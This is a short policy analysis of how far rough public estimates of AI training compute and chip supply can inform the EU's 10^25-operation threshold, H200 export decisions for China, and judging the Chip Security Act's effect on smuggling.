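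Rough public estimates are good enough for some uses of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A regulator can plan its workload from an estimate that 24 to 55 models exceed the threshold. Classifying individual models is harder. Epoch AI's error ranges place Grok 3 and Grok 4 above the threshold, but DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 could each be on either side. This uncertainty may not matter much, because the EU's AI Office can ask a developer for the real figure, and a rough estimate is enough to show which developers to ask. But the office can't ask developers it doesn't know about. Even exact compute figures also wouldn't show whether 10^25 is the right threshold, since that depends on which models cause harm.

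Rough estimates are more useful for deciding whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Estimates of Chinese production vary widely. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was already 530,000.

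An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so three million H200s would be more than five times the highest of these figures. They would more than double China's total computing power, whether smugglers had brought in 290,000 H100e or 1.6 million. A government that wanted to keep China's computing power low would reject the sale at either end of that range.

The weak point in that analysis was its assumption about demand. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, the US Commerce Secretary said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. Researchers could not have predicted this from better data on chips.

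Rough estimates are much less useful for judging whether a rule has worked. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). If it passed and cut smuggling in half, outside researchers probably couldn't detect the change, because the top of the current estimated range is more than five times the bottom. The location checks might reveal it if the companies or the government published the results.
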